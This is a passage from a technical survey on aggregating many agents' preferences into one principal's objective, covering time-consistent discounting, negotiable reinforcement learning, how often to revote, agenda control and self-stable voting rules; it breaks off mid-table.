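Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The sum of utilities is not stationary if discount factors differ, since in period 0 the two agents together prefer 10 to 13 when the choice is immediate and 13 to 10 when it is distant. The group can therefore be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. It can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with an unstated assumption of time invariance.

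To do so, it has to change the agents' weights at a particular rate. If agent i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor δᵢ, its weight after t periods must be proportional to

wᵢ × δᵢᵗ

For the two agents, starting from equal weights, this gives:

| Period | Weight of the agent with 0.5 | Weight of the agent with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
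| 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

With the weights for period 10, waiting for 13 is worth about 11.7 and taking 10 is worth 10, so the principal waits as planned.

Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights equal and always measuring each agent's lifetime utility from period 0. A designer should therefore state on the ballot the date from which utilities are discounted. "Maximise the sum of discounted utilities" is incomplete, because the principal could discount from the date of the vote or from the start of each new round. If it discounts from each new round, it will abandon its own plans even in a static scheme, where agents vote only once.

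The agents' own preferences don't show which version is right, since a single agent with a constant discount factor is both time-consistent and time-invariant. Millner and Heal favour consistency when the group's members stay the same. They imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each half, and ten years later Ada has spent far more of hers than Bertha. A consistent planner leaves them alone, but one who starts again and still wants equal shares would have to take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. If the sisters expected this, Bertha would have less reason to save and Ada would have even less.

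The example is less persuasive for shared goods. Ada spent her own half, but an impatient agent whose weight falls to 0.003 must accept whatever the patient agent wants for both of them. Millner and Heal also accept that time invariance is more plausible when different groups decide at different times, as successive generations do. The case for holding agents to the original weights is therefore weaker if many of them joined after the vote.

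### When repeated voting carries out one plan

*Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) models a series of committees. A new committee meets at every moment and decides how much of a public asset to consume, knowing that later committees will do the same. Members share one utility function but disagree about the discount rate, where a higher rate means less patience. The range of opinions is the same in every committee.

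Suppose a committee's three members favour rates of 1, 2 and 6 per cent a year. If the committee maximises the sum of their discounted utilities and utility is the logarithm of consumption, it ends up consuming 1.8 per cent of the asset a year, the harmonic mean of the three rates. The result is inefficient because every committee would prefer a different path but can't make later committees follow it.

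If the members instead vote on current consumption, the committee consumes 2 per cent a year. The median member would choose the same rate if it controlled the asset forever, and later committees continue the plan. The members who favour 2 and 6 per cent both prefer this to 1.8 per cent. Millner and Heal prove that a majority always prefers the voting outcome, whatever weights the utilitarian committee gives its members. With discount rates taken from a survey of economists, voting often does better even by the utilitarian committees' own measure.

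This is compatible with Jackson and Yariv's result about voting cycles because the ballots differ. Their voters compare whole streams, which can differ in many ways at once, while the committees vote on a single number, and members with the same utility function can be ordered by patience. Repeated votes on one number can therefore produce a stable plan, provided that agents foresee the later votes and differ mainly in patience.

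### Rewards that depend on history

A principal that uses reinforcement learning usually receives a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and the principal's current action. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that when objectives have different discount factors, no Markovian combination of them can simultaneously satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, stick to its plans, give every objective some influence, and be indifferent between two options whenever all the objectives are.

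Pitis illustrates the problem with someone who chooses between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

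The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the choice looks the same, so the person plays again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan.

To stop putting off work, the person has to remember having played. After each day, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth 2.68 and working at once is worth 2.70, so the person works. The system needs to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

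With constant discount factors, this number depends only on how much time has passed, and the weights change as Millner and Heal require. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and action, and the principal then has to track what happened as well as when. The proof does not determine which discount factor the principal itself should use, which Pitis regards as an ethical question.

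Pitis also argues against following this rule for long periods, because it lets the preferences of the first period decide everything that follows. One alternative is to start again after a fixed number of periods, which amounts to a new vote with the old ballots. The other, called historical discounting, mixes the weight carried over from the past with the agent's current weight:

new weight = η × carried-over weight + (1 − η) × current weight

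Here η is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the principal always follows the original plan, and at 0 it starts afresh every period.

Suppose the agents with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 always have equal current weights, and the principal's own discount factor and η are both 0.9. The impatient agent's share of the total weight then settles at about 0.17 instead of falling towards zero, so it keeps some influence over other decisions. In period 10 the principal still waits for the 13, as planned, and it would do so for any η above about 0.70.

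In a numerical example, Pitis lets preferences change over ten periods, so that occasional play becomes valuable. By the first period's preferences, the outcome is worth 3.20 when η is 1, about 3.11 when it is 0.9 and about 2.64 when it is 0. Most of the benefit of commitment remains at 0.9, even though the later preferences eventually take over. Pitis didn't test this with agents who respond to the principal's rules.

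### Agents with different beliefs

Weights may also have to change because agents expect different things to happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a machine should act for two people with different goals and beliefs. He looks for Pareto-efficient policies, meaning that no other policy would make one person better off without making the other worse off, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

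In his example, a robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. With equal weights that never change, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. But the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it.

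Critch proves that every Pareto-efficient policy follows this pattern. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and changes their weights according to how well they predicted what it observes:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two agents start with equal weights, and one gave an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2 if the event happens, and 0.2 and 0.8 if it doesn't. An agent that wins two such bets in a row has a weight of about 0.94, and one that wins three has about 0.98. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present the same result and build a simple learning agent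 that settles bets this way.

Agents could adopt this rule in a single vote, as in a static scheme. The principal's objective would then change in response to events, as in a dynamic scheme, but without further votes. If the agents have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the scheme is an ordinary static one.

In Hanson's futarchy, a trader who predicts wrongly loses money but can still vote on the goal, while here an agent who predicts wrongly loses influence over the goal itself. This is hard to defend as fair, because predicting events well doesn't make an agent's interests more important. The argument for it is that every agent expects to gain.

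Those expectations can't all be right. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake produces 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, Alice and Bob each get 15 on average instead of 20. The policy is efficient only when judged by what each of them believed beforehand, or, as Desai and colleagues put it, "as evaluated before the agent has taken any actions". A designer who thinks the agents are overconfident has a good reason to keep the weights fixed.

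The theorem also assumes that the agents know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this assumption critical, because people would normally revise their beliefs on learning that others disagree. If Alice knows Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests she might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information.

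In a multi-agent system, agents may also be able to cause the events they predicted. An agent that forecast low output, for example, could work less and gain weight when output fell. Any bets should therefore be about events the agents can't influence.

### When agents would want to leave

An agreement that everyone welcomed at the start can later become a bad deal for someone. If the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing and would leave to get 12 on his own if he could. The impatient agent is in a similar position in period 10, when it would like to take the 10 immediately but has almost no weight left.

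Critch's theorem doesn't account for what agents could get elsewhere, and he lists this among the problems still to solve. One remedy is to make the bet smaller. Suppose that, whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it equally with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives it all to whoever predicted the colour correctly. The loser then expects 12 and has no reason to leave, while the winner expects 24. Before the colour is known, Alice and Bob each expect 22.8, which is still more than the 20 they would each get if the robot always split the cake equally. This works only if the loser must decide whether to leave before the robot makes the random draw.

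Outside options also give agents a reason to lie. Critch notes that Alice might exaggerate what she could get elsewhere so that Bob offers her a higher weight, and that agents might also misreport their beliefs. An agent that later discovers such a lie has a better case for leaving than one that simply lost a bet.

If events stay within what the agreement allowed for, the agents will never all want to leave at once. The principal is still maximising a weighted sum of their expected utilities, so as long as every weight is above zero, any change that helps one agent hurts another. Requiring a unanimous vote to reopen the agreement would therefore protect it from agents whose weights have fallen, while still letting the group abandon it after a surprise that makes it worse for everyone. A simple majority gives much less protection. If one of three agents predicts well and the other two predict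 badly, those two can vote to restore equal weights, which takes away the weight the first agent gained.

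## Voting again: how often, and how far the objective may move

In a dynamic scheme, the agents routinely vote again on the objective, so the designer has to decide in advance when they vote and how much a single vote can change it.

| Decision | One option | Reason for it | Alternative | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to vote | On fixed dates | Agents can plan around the dates | When a trigger occurs | The group can respond to a sudden change |
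| How often | Rarely | Everyone has time to adapt | Often | The objective stays close to what agents want |
| What the result does | It replaces the old objective | The result is easy to understand | It moves the old objective part of the way | Each change is less of a shock |
| Majority for a change | More than half | A minority can't block the change | A larger share | The objective reverses less often |
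| How far the rules may move | Any distance | The principal can act on the vote at once | At most δ | Agents know roughly what to expect |

### How long to wait between votes

A simple formula can give a rough illustration of the interval between votes, though it rests on strong assumptions. Suppose every vote changes the objective, and the principal and agents then need *a* steps to adapt, losing *c* per step. Meanwhile, what the agents want drifts away from what they voted for, so the loss from an outdated objective grows by *d* with each step.

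If K steps pass between votes, adaptation costs ca per interval, or ca/K per step. The loss from the outdated objective rises from 0 to dK, so it averages dK/2. The average loss per step is therefore

ca/K + dK/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

K = √(2ca/d)

With a = 120, c = 0.3 and d = 0.0002, the best interval is 600 steps and the average loss is 0.12. Voting every 300 or 1,200 steps, half or twice the best interval, raises the loss by only a quarter, to 0.15. Rough estimates of a, c and d are therefore good enough.

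The formula leaves out several things. If the ballot offers only the sum and the minimum, most votes may confirm the old objective and require no adaptation, which favours shorter intervals. But frequent votes discourage investments that take several rounds to yield a return, such as agent 1's equipment, which favours longer intervals. The formula also assumes that adaptation finishes before the next vote, which is false for these values of c and d if adaptation takes more than 3,000 steps. The loss is an average, so it could fall entirely on one agent.

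### Fixed dates or a trigger

Instead of setting dates, the designer could call a vote whenever the loss from the outdated objective reaches a certain level, say the 0.12 that it reaches after 600 steps in the example. If the drift is steady, this gives the same total loss per step as voting every 600 steps, even if the designer has misjudged the rate of drift. Suppose the drift is twice as fast as expected. With a vote every 600 steps, the average loss per step is 0.06 from adaptation and 0.12 from the outdated objective. The trigger leads to a vote every 300 steps, so the average loss is 0.12 from adaptation and 0.06 from the outdated objective. The total is 0.18 either way.

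A trigger is better than a fixed schedule when conditions change suddenly. If a sudden change causes a loss of 0.12, the trigger starts a vote immediately, while agents who vote every 600 steps wait 300 steps on average.

However, agents may be able to trigger a vote themselves. Suppose a vote follows whenever someone's income falls below 2.5. Under policy A agent 3 earns 3, but it could work less for a round, earn 2.4 and force a vote. It would lose 0.6 that round, then gain 2 per round if the group switched to policy B. Even if B lasts only one round, agent 3 gains on average as long as B has a better than 30 per cent chance of winning. A trigger should therefore depend on something no single agent controls. A reasonable compromise is to vote on fixed dates, allow an early vote after a large shock, and rule out any new vote until the agents have adapted to the last one.

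### Why learning needs separate time scales

A principal that learns by trial and error has to wait for the agents to adapt before it can judge a rule. Suppose the objective is to maximise the minimum income, and one of three agents earns nothing. The other two earn 60 in total, and a 20 per cent tax, shared equally among all three, gives each agent 4. When the principal raises the tax to 50 per cent, everyone at first works as before and each share rises to 10. Once the agents have adapted, they earn only 18 in total and each share falls to 3. A principal that judges the new tax immediately will wrongly conclude that it raises the minimum income.

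The agents have a similar problem, since what an agent learned under a 20 per cent tax may be wrong under a 50 per cent tax. If the tax changes at every step, the agent is always learning about a situation that has already passed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

In the apple-picking game, Zhang and colleagues train the principal at the same speed as the agents. They limit how high taxes can go during training, but still warn that non-stationarity can cause problems. They also cite a 2020 result for games with one leader and one follower. If the leader learns much more slowly than the follower, a common learning method reaches a point where the leader can't gain from small changes, except in some degenerate cases. This result is only a guide for a principal with many agents, because the agents' behaviour also depends on one another.

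Votes need to be even less frequent because the principal has to learn again after each change of objective. If it needs to try ten tax schedules after each vote, and the agents take 120 steps to adapt to each, adaptation takes 1,200 steps. The formula then gives an interval of about 1,900 steps between votes instead of 600.

The principal can save time by learning how each rule affects every agent's income, rather than only how well the rule serves the current objective. For example, Policy A gives the agents incomes of 12, 6 and 3 whether the principal wants a high total or a high minimum. After a vote, the principal can use the same figures to calculate how well the policy serves the new objective.

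### A cycle that continues from round to round

Even with well-spaced votes, the objective may never settle. Take the earlier majority cycle among the utilitarian (U), Nash (N) and egalitarian (E) objectives, and suppose each vote is between the sitting objective and one challenger:

| Vote | Sitting objective | Challenger | Who votes for the challenger | Incomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
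| 1 | U | E | Agents 2 and 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 2 | E | N | Agents 1 and 2 | 9, 7, 3 |
| 3 | N | U | Agents 1 and 3 | 14, 3, 4 |

After three votes the agents are back at U, though none of them has changed their mind, and the same challengers can win again. A principal that learns slowly may never get good at serving any of the three objectives.

The loss caused by each change can end the cycle. Suppose every agent loses 1.5 with each change and votes with that loss in mind. Agent 3 gains only 1 when E replaces U or U replaces N, so it opposes both changes. If the agents start with U or N, they keep it, and if they start with E, they move to N and stay there.

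The cycle continues only because each ballot has just one challenger to the sitting objective. If the agents instead ranked all three objectives in every round, any rule that uses only the rankings and doesn't involve chance or favour the sitting objective would give the same result until someone's ranking changed. The Borda count, for example, gives each objective 3 points here, so a fixed tie-break would decide.

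### How far the objective can wander

When agents vote on more than one weight, a series of majority votes can do worse than cycle through the same options. Suppose the principal maximises total income plus a weighted term for leisure and another for the minimum income, and the agents vote on both weights at once, each from 0 to 100. Agent 1 wants (40, 40), agent 2 wants (60, 40) and agent 3 wants (50, 60), and each prefers whichever option is closer to its favourite.

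| Option | Won the votes of | Agent 1's distance | Agent 2's distance | Agent 3's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (50, 45) | – | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| Vote 1: (50, 36) | Agents 1 and 2 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 24.0 |
| Vote 2: (68, 45) | Agents 2 and 3 | 28.4 | 9.4 | 23.4 |
| Vote 3: (28, 65) | Agents 1 and 3 | 27.7 | 40.6 | 22.6 |

Each change benefits two of the three agents, but after three votes the objective is further from every agent's favourite than it was at the start.

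*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that this is normal when options vary in several dimensions. Almost all options belong to one large majority cycle, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. The result needs only weak assumptions, mainly that preferences are continuous and that no two agents have the same preferences even over a small region. McKelvey notes that the series can end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the table.

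Someone has to choose the challengers that lead there. If a fourth ballot offered the original weights, all three agents would vote for them. McKelvey concluded in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that a person who controls the agenda, knows everyone's preferences and faces voters who don't look ahead can almost always get the result they want.

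*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that this power has practical limits. A median line has no more than half of the agents' favourites on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk, and its centre is roughly the middle of the group. If agents prefer options closer to their favourites, each vote can move the result away from this centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the example, the radius is about 6.2, so each vote can move the weights outward by at most about 12.4.

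Moving inward is much easier, since Feld and colleagues show that one or two votes are enough to reach any option closer to the centre than the current one. They expect the yolk to be small in most groups, especially large ones. Reaching an extreme result would then take a long series of proposals that swing back and forth across the range of options, which the agents would probably notice. The table shows that a group of three lacks this protection.

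### When the principal chooses the challengers

Agents who look ahead may not be safe either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a group that holds several ballots before a decision takes effect. An agenda setter, who has no vote, picks each proposal after seeing the previous result. The voters foresee everything that will follow, and the setter can't commit to future proposals.

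In their example there are four options. If the principal is the setter and three agents vote, the preferences are:

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Principal | w, x, y, z |
| Agent 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Agent 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Agent 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current option is z and there are three ballots. The principal proposes y, then x, then w, and every proposal passes. Working backwards shows why:

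1. On the last ballot, the principal proposes the option it likes best among those that would win. If x is the current option, the result is w. If it is y, the result is x, and if it is z, the result is y.
2. With two ballots left, starting from y therefore leads to w, while starting from z leads to x.
3. On the first ballot, the agents know that y leads to w and that keeping z leads to x. Agents 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

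The principal gets its favourite, although all three agents would rather have kept z. With only two ballots the result would be x, and with one it would be y. If the principal had to announce all its proposals in advance, x would be the best it could get.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough ballots, the setter always gets its favourite option if and only if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. This condition holds if proposals can include side payments, and three ballots are then enough under majority rule. In the standard model, where voters prefer options closer to their own ideal, the condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions but usually fails with one or two. This is a strong argument for putting a single weight on the ballot.

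The result depends on a deadline. In earlier work cited by Ali and colleagues, the group can reconsider indefinitely and the setter has much less power. Their theorem also assumes that only the final decision matters, whereas in a dynamic scheme the agents earn income under every objective they adopt. It therefore applies more directly to several ballots within one voting session than to votes in successive rounds. A designer can avoid most of the danger by holding one ballot per round and letting the agents, or a random draw, choose the challenger.

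### Supermajorities and defaults

A large enough supermajority makes cycles impossible. In a cycle of three objectives, an agent with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three changes. Average support for the changes is therefore at most two thirds, so the cycle can't happen if every change needs more than that. With ten objectives, the threshold has to be above nine tenths to rule out every cycle. Caplin and Nalebuff found a lower threshold, 64 per cent, by making assumptions about how voters' preferences are spread.

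A supermajority rule favours whoever benefits from the current objective. With three agents, a threshold of more than two thirds requires all three to agree. Agent 1 would block any change from U, agent 2 any change from N and agent 3 any change from E. The agents would therefore keep whichever objective they started with, even if two of them wanted to replace it.

The designer can reduce this advantage by making each objective expire. If no option gets the required majority at the next vote, the principal uses a default the designer set in advance. This shifts the protection from the last winner to whoever likes the default best. If the agents must be unanimous and the default is U, agent 1 can secure an income of 14 in every round by rejecting anything else. If the default is E, agent 3 can secure its favourite in the same way. The principal therefore shouldn't choose the default.

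### Moving only part of the way

Averaging each result with the old objective can prevent repeated reversals. Suppose the agents vote alternately for weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the minimum, perhaps because conditions change with the seasons. If the principal moves a quarter of the way towards each result, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. In the example with policies A and B, both values lead to A, whereas adopting each result in full would make the principal switch policies after every vote. Averaging therefore helps agents 1 and 2, who prefer A, but agent 3 loses the rounds it would otherwise have had under B.

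Averaging encourages agents to exaggerate, even when the voting rule is the median. Suppose the old weight is 0.2 and five agents want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. If they report honestly, the median is 0.4, and moving a quarter of the way there gives 0.25. But an agent that wants 0.4 in the coming round can offset the averaging by reporting 1. If all the agents do this, their reports are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1 and 1. The median is now 1, and the weight moves to 0.4, as it would have with honest reports and no averaging. The reports also no longer match what the agents want.

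A cap on the size of each change avoids this problem. If the weight moves towards the median by at most 0.1 per vote, it goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.4. Agents can't speed this up by exaggerating. A cap still favours agents who like the old objective, but only until the weight reaches the median.

The cap can also shrink over time. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) ask randomly chosen voters, one after another, to improve the solution by moving it no further than a cap. The cap for voter t is the initial cap divided by t, so if the first voter can move the solution by up to 0.1, the second can move it by up to 0.05 and the third by up to 0.033. With enough voters, these caps add up to more than any fixed distance, so early voters can't lock in the result. If the cap halved with each voter, the total movement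 could never exceed 0.2.

How one measures distance also matters. In an experiment, over 2,000 online workers adjusted the US federal budget under three kinds of limit. Only a separate limit on each budget item consistently led to a single stable solution. Limits on the total change, or on the straight-line distance, led to several different ones. In theory, separate limits lead to the median of the voters' preferred amounts for each item, provided that how much a voter values one item doesn't depend on the others.

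This result supports separate caps when the ballot contains several weights. However, Garg and colleagues assume a very large population in which nobody votes twice, so one dishonest voter hardly matters. A few agents who vote repeatedly each have more influence, and they could also trade support on different items. A shrinking cap also slows the objective's response if preferences change later.

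### Limiting the rules instead of the objective

The limit δ restricts how far the principal can move its rules, whatever the agents vote for. Feld and colleagues studied a similar limit on how far each proposal can be from the current option. With a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6, a vote can still move the result outward by the full 2 units when the current option is 2 units from the centre. The most it can move outward falls to about 0.6 at a distance of 10 and to 0.2 at a distance of 30, but steps towards the centre can still be as long as 6. A limit on each step therefore slows drift towards extremes far more than it slows movement back towards the centre.

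Their limit applies to the options on the ballot, so it is closer to a cap on the weights than to δ. With δ, the objective can keep cycling while the rules barely move. This protects agents from sudden changes but can also make their votes almost meaningless.

The effect of a limit on how far the objective may move depends largely on the starting point φ₀. In the apple-picking game, φ₀ is a tax of zero, and Zhang and colleagues set no limit. Suppose a designer let each tax rate differ from φ₀ by at most 20 percentage points. If φ₀ stayed at zero, no rate could exceed 20 per cent, even if the agents voted unanimously for the egalitarian objective. The limit would permanently benefit agents who pick many apples. If φ₀ were instead the previous round's rates, taxes could reach 40 per cent in the second round and 100 per cent in the fifth, so the limit would only give those agents time to prepare.

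### Voting on the voting procedure

The agents may also want to change the procedure itself, such as the interval between votes or the majority needed to change the objective. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it. They give a contrasting example from California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds majority but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 per cent of voters approved lowering it to 55 per cent.

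In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. Voters choose the rule before they know what they will want on an issue, but they know how likely they are to favour change. If all are equally likely to favour it, they all prefer simple majority, even if that likelihood is low, because each voter is more likely to be on the larger side of any split.

When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one example with five voters, three each favour change half the time and prefer a requirement of two votes. The fourth favours change three times in eight and prefers a requirement of three votes. The fifth favours it three times in sixteen and prefers four.

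| Votes needed now | Who wants a different number | Their proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five voters | 2 |
| 2 | Voters 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 5 | All five voters | 4 |

In every row, those who want a change have enough votes to make it, so the requirement could alternate between two and three votes forever.

The usual remedy is to make changing the voting procedure harder than making an ordinary decision. This often works, but even a two-thirds requirement can fail. Barberà and Jackson describe a group of 16 in which 11 voters almost always want change and 5 almost never do. The 11 would prefer a rule under which six votes are enough, and they can replace majority rule with it because they make up just over two thirds of the group. Two camps of eight could then reverse each other's decisions indefinitely. In the model, simple majority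 for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing the rule requires unanimity, because at least one voter opposes raising the number of votes required and at least one opposes lowering it.

Unanimity gives less protection if amendments can hand power to a particular voter. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) studies a group that repeatedly bargains with an outsider, such as a customs union that offers lower tariffs to another country. In the paper's terms, the outsider is the "agent" and the group's members are the "principals", who correspond to the voting agents in a dynamic scheme. In each period, the members can use their current procedure to amend it, and then they choose a joint offer. The outsider is sure to accept a generous offer but may reject a less generous one. Its response to the less generous offer shows how much it is willing to accept.

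Suppose five members decide by majority. Two want a deal immediately, and two would rather risk a less generous offer. The fifth would support a generous offer only if it could control all future offers. Otherwise, it would rather learn more about the outsider now, because the members will disagree less later if they know what the outsider will accept. The two who want a deal immediately can therefore vote with the fifth to give it permanent control in return for a generous offer.

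The same thing can happen under unanimity. If the other four members all want a deal immediately, it suits everyone to give the fifth member control, so nobody vetoes it. Anesi and Buisseret prove that if the members care enough about the short term, the procedure eventually becomes a dictatorship with probability 1. The dictatorship may be informal, with one member holding a veto and always making the first proposal.

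Agents who vote on an objective could make a similar trade. For example, agent 1 could offer agent 2 control of all future votes in return for supporting the sum today. Barberà and Jackson's result doesn't cover such trades because their voters can only change a number that applies equally to everyone. A designer can let agents amend the interval or the required majority, preferably by a near-unanimous vote, but should forbid amendments that give one agent powers the others don't have.

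## When outcomes change the next vote

The outcome of one round can change what the agents want in the next. An agent may come to like an objective after working under it, or vote against a new objective because it fears what a later majority will do with it. Agents and the principal can also try to influence the next result by how they act before the vote.

### A voting rule as a long-run plan

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model sincere changes of mind as a Markov decision process. Each state is a preference profile, which lists every agent's current ranking of the options, and each action is a choice of winner. After every decision, each agent's ranking may change, with probabilities that depend on its old ranking and on the winner. A policy specifies which option wins in each state, so it is a voting rule.

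The designer also chooses a reward, such as 1 point whenever the winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other. The best policy yields the highest discounted total of points over time.

Suppose three agents choose between the sum and the minimum. While the sum is in force, each agent that prefers the minimum has a one-half chance each round of switching to the sum, perhaps because it finds better-paid work. No agent switches while the minimum is in force. Each round's reward is the number of agents whose preferred objective is in force, and the discount factor is 0.9.

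| Agents who prefer the sum | Value of always using the sum | Value of always using the minimum | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 | 30 | Minimum |
| 1 | 26.4 | 20 | Sum |
| 2 | 28.2 | 10 | Sum |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | Sum |

In the second row, the best long-run rule overrides a majority of two, because those two agents will probably come to prefer the sum. A designer who finds this unacceptable can require the rule to pick any option a majority prefers to all others. The minimum then stays in place, and the value falls from 26.4 to 20.

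Parkes and Procaccia show how to compute the best policy under conditions of this kind. The easiest conditions to handle depend only on the current rankings. Examples are the majority condition and the Pareto condition, which forbids choosing an option if every agent prefers the same alternative to it. For these, the algorithm removes the forbidden winners from each state.

Non-dictatorship is harder because it concerns the rule as a whole. The algorithm has to search through different ways of satisfying the condition, and the policy it finds is the best only for a given starting profile. The condition also has a loophole because it covers every possible profile, including ones that never occur. A rule can therefore count as non-dictatorial even if it picks the same agent's favourite in every profile the group reaches.

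The number of profiles grows very quickly. With 20 agents and three options, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by sorting agents into types whose rankings change with the same probabilities. Within a type, only the number of agents holding each ranking matters. The three agents in the example are all one type, so their eight profiles shrink to the four rows of the table. If agent 3's ranking changed with different probabilities from the others', there would be six cases: zero, one or two supporters of the sum among agents 1 and 2, combined with either preference of agent 3.

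With three options, the number of cases falls to 53,130 for 20 agents of one type, and to about 9 million for two types of ten agents each. This reduction works only if the reward also does not depend on which agent holds which ranking.

The main practical obstacle is obtaining the probabilities. Parkes and Procaccia take them as given and suggest estimating them with machine learning or methods from marketing. They also assume that the designer knows the agents' true rankings.

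### Voters who come round to the winner

*A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) uses the same framework and specifies how agents' rankings change. When an option wins, each agent that didn't rank it first either keeps its ranking or moves to the closest ranking with the winner on top. The reward is again the number of agents that rank the winner first.

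They prove that the probabilities can be set so that the best long-run rule always picks the option closest to unanimity. An option's distance from unanimity is the total change in rankings needed to put it first on every ballot. If an agent's ranking is at distance d and the discount factor is γ, the agent comes round in each round with probability

p = (1/γ) × [1/d − (1 − γ)]

The effect can be seen with the nine agents from the earlier comparison of voting rules, who rank the utilitarian (U), Nash (N) and egalitarian (E) objectives. Suppose each agent's second choice is at distance 2 and its third choice at distance 4. With γ = 0.9, an agent comes to support the winner with probability 0.44 if it ranked the winner second and 0.17 if it ranked the winner third.

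| Objective | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Total distance | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 74 |
| N | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 76 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 66 |

U pleases the most agents at first, but N does better in the long run because its opponents change their minds sooner. With these distances, the Borda count is the best rule. If all opponents changed their minds at the same rate, the best rule would be to pick the option with the most first choices, which is U.

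Boutilier and Procaccia chose the probabilities to make the theorem hold, and they call their results "a proof of concept". The theorem is therefore not evidence that real voters behave this way, although a designer could program simulated agents to do so. It does show that the best voting rule can depend on how the losers respond. A designer who expects the losers to become more hostile after a defeat has no reason to rely on the theorem.

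### When every agent prefers the worse long-run option

Kulkarni and Neth (2020) argue in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* that when choices change preferences, it can be a mistake to follow the seemingly obvious rule that a group should never choose Y if everyone prefers X.

Suppose X gives every agent a utility of 5 per round and Y gives 4. After one round of Y, the agents learn to use it better, and it then gives them 8 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing X gives each agent a total utility of 50, while always choosing Y gives 76. The Pareto condition forbids Y in the first round, so the group never reaches the rounds in which Y would be better.

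Kulkarni and Neth therefore apply the condition to the reward instead of the policy. Choosing X must bring a higher immediate reward than choosing Y, but the policy may still choose Y for the sake of later rewards. Parkes and Procaccia disagree, and expect an organisation's members to be outraged if it ever overrode a unanimous preference.

The choice between X and Y depends largely on whether the ballots account for the later change in the agents' tastes. If the agents had considered the later rounds and foreseen this change, they would have voted for Y and there would be no conflict. If they foresaw it and still wanted X, the case for Y would rest on what they will prefer later, which is a weak basis for overruling everyone who can vote today.

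Kulkarni and Neth also require the reward to meet four conditions, including the Pareto condition and equal treatment of agents, and to use units of utility that are comparable between agents. They prove that such a reward must rank options by the sum of utilities. A designer who accepts all four conditions has already chosen the utilitarian objective, so the agents have no objective left to vote on.

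### Why majorities try too few new objectives

Agents who look ahead may reject a new objective even when trying it would benefit the group. Suppose three agents can try a new objective for one round and then vote on whether to keep it for one more. Each agent independently gains 3 per round with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 1 per round. Nobody knows who will gain until the trial ends.

| Agents who gain | Probability | Total in the second round if kept | Planner who maximises the total | Majority vote |
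|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | −3 | Drops it | Drops it |
| 1 | 0.384 | +1 | Keeps it | Drops it |
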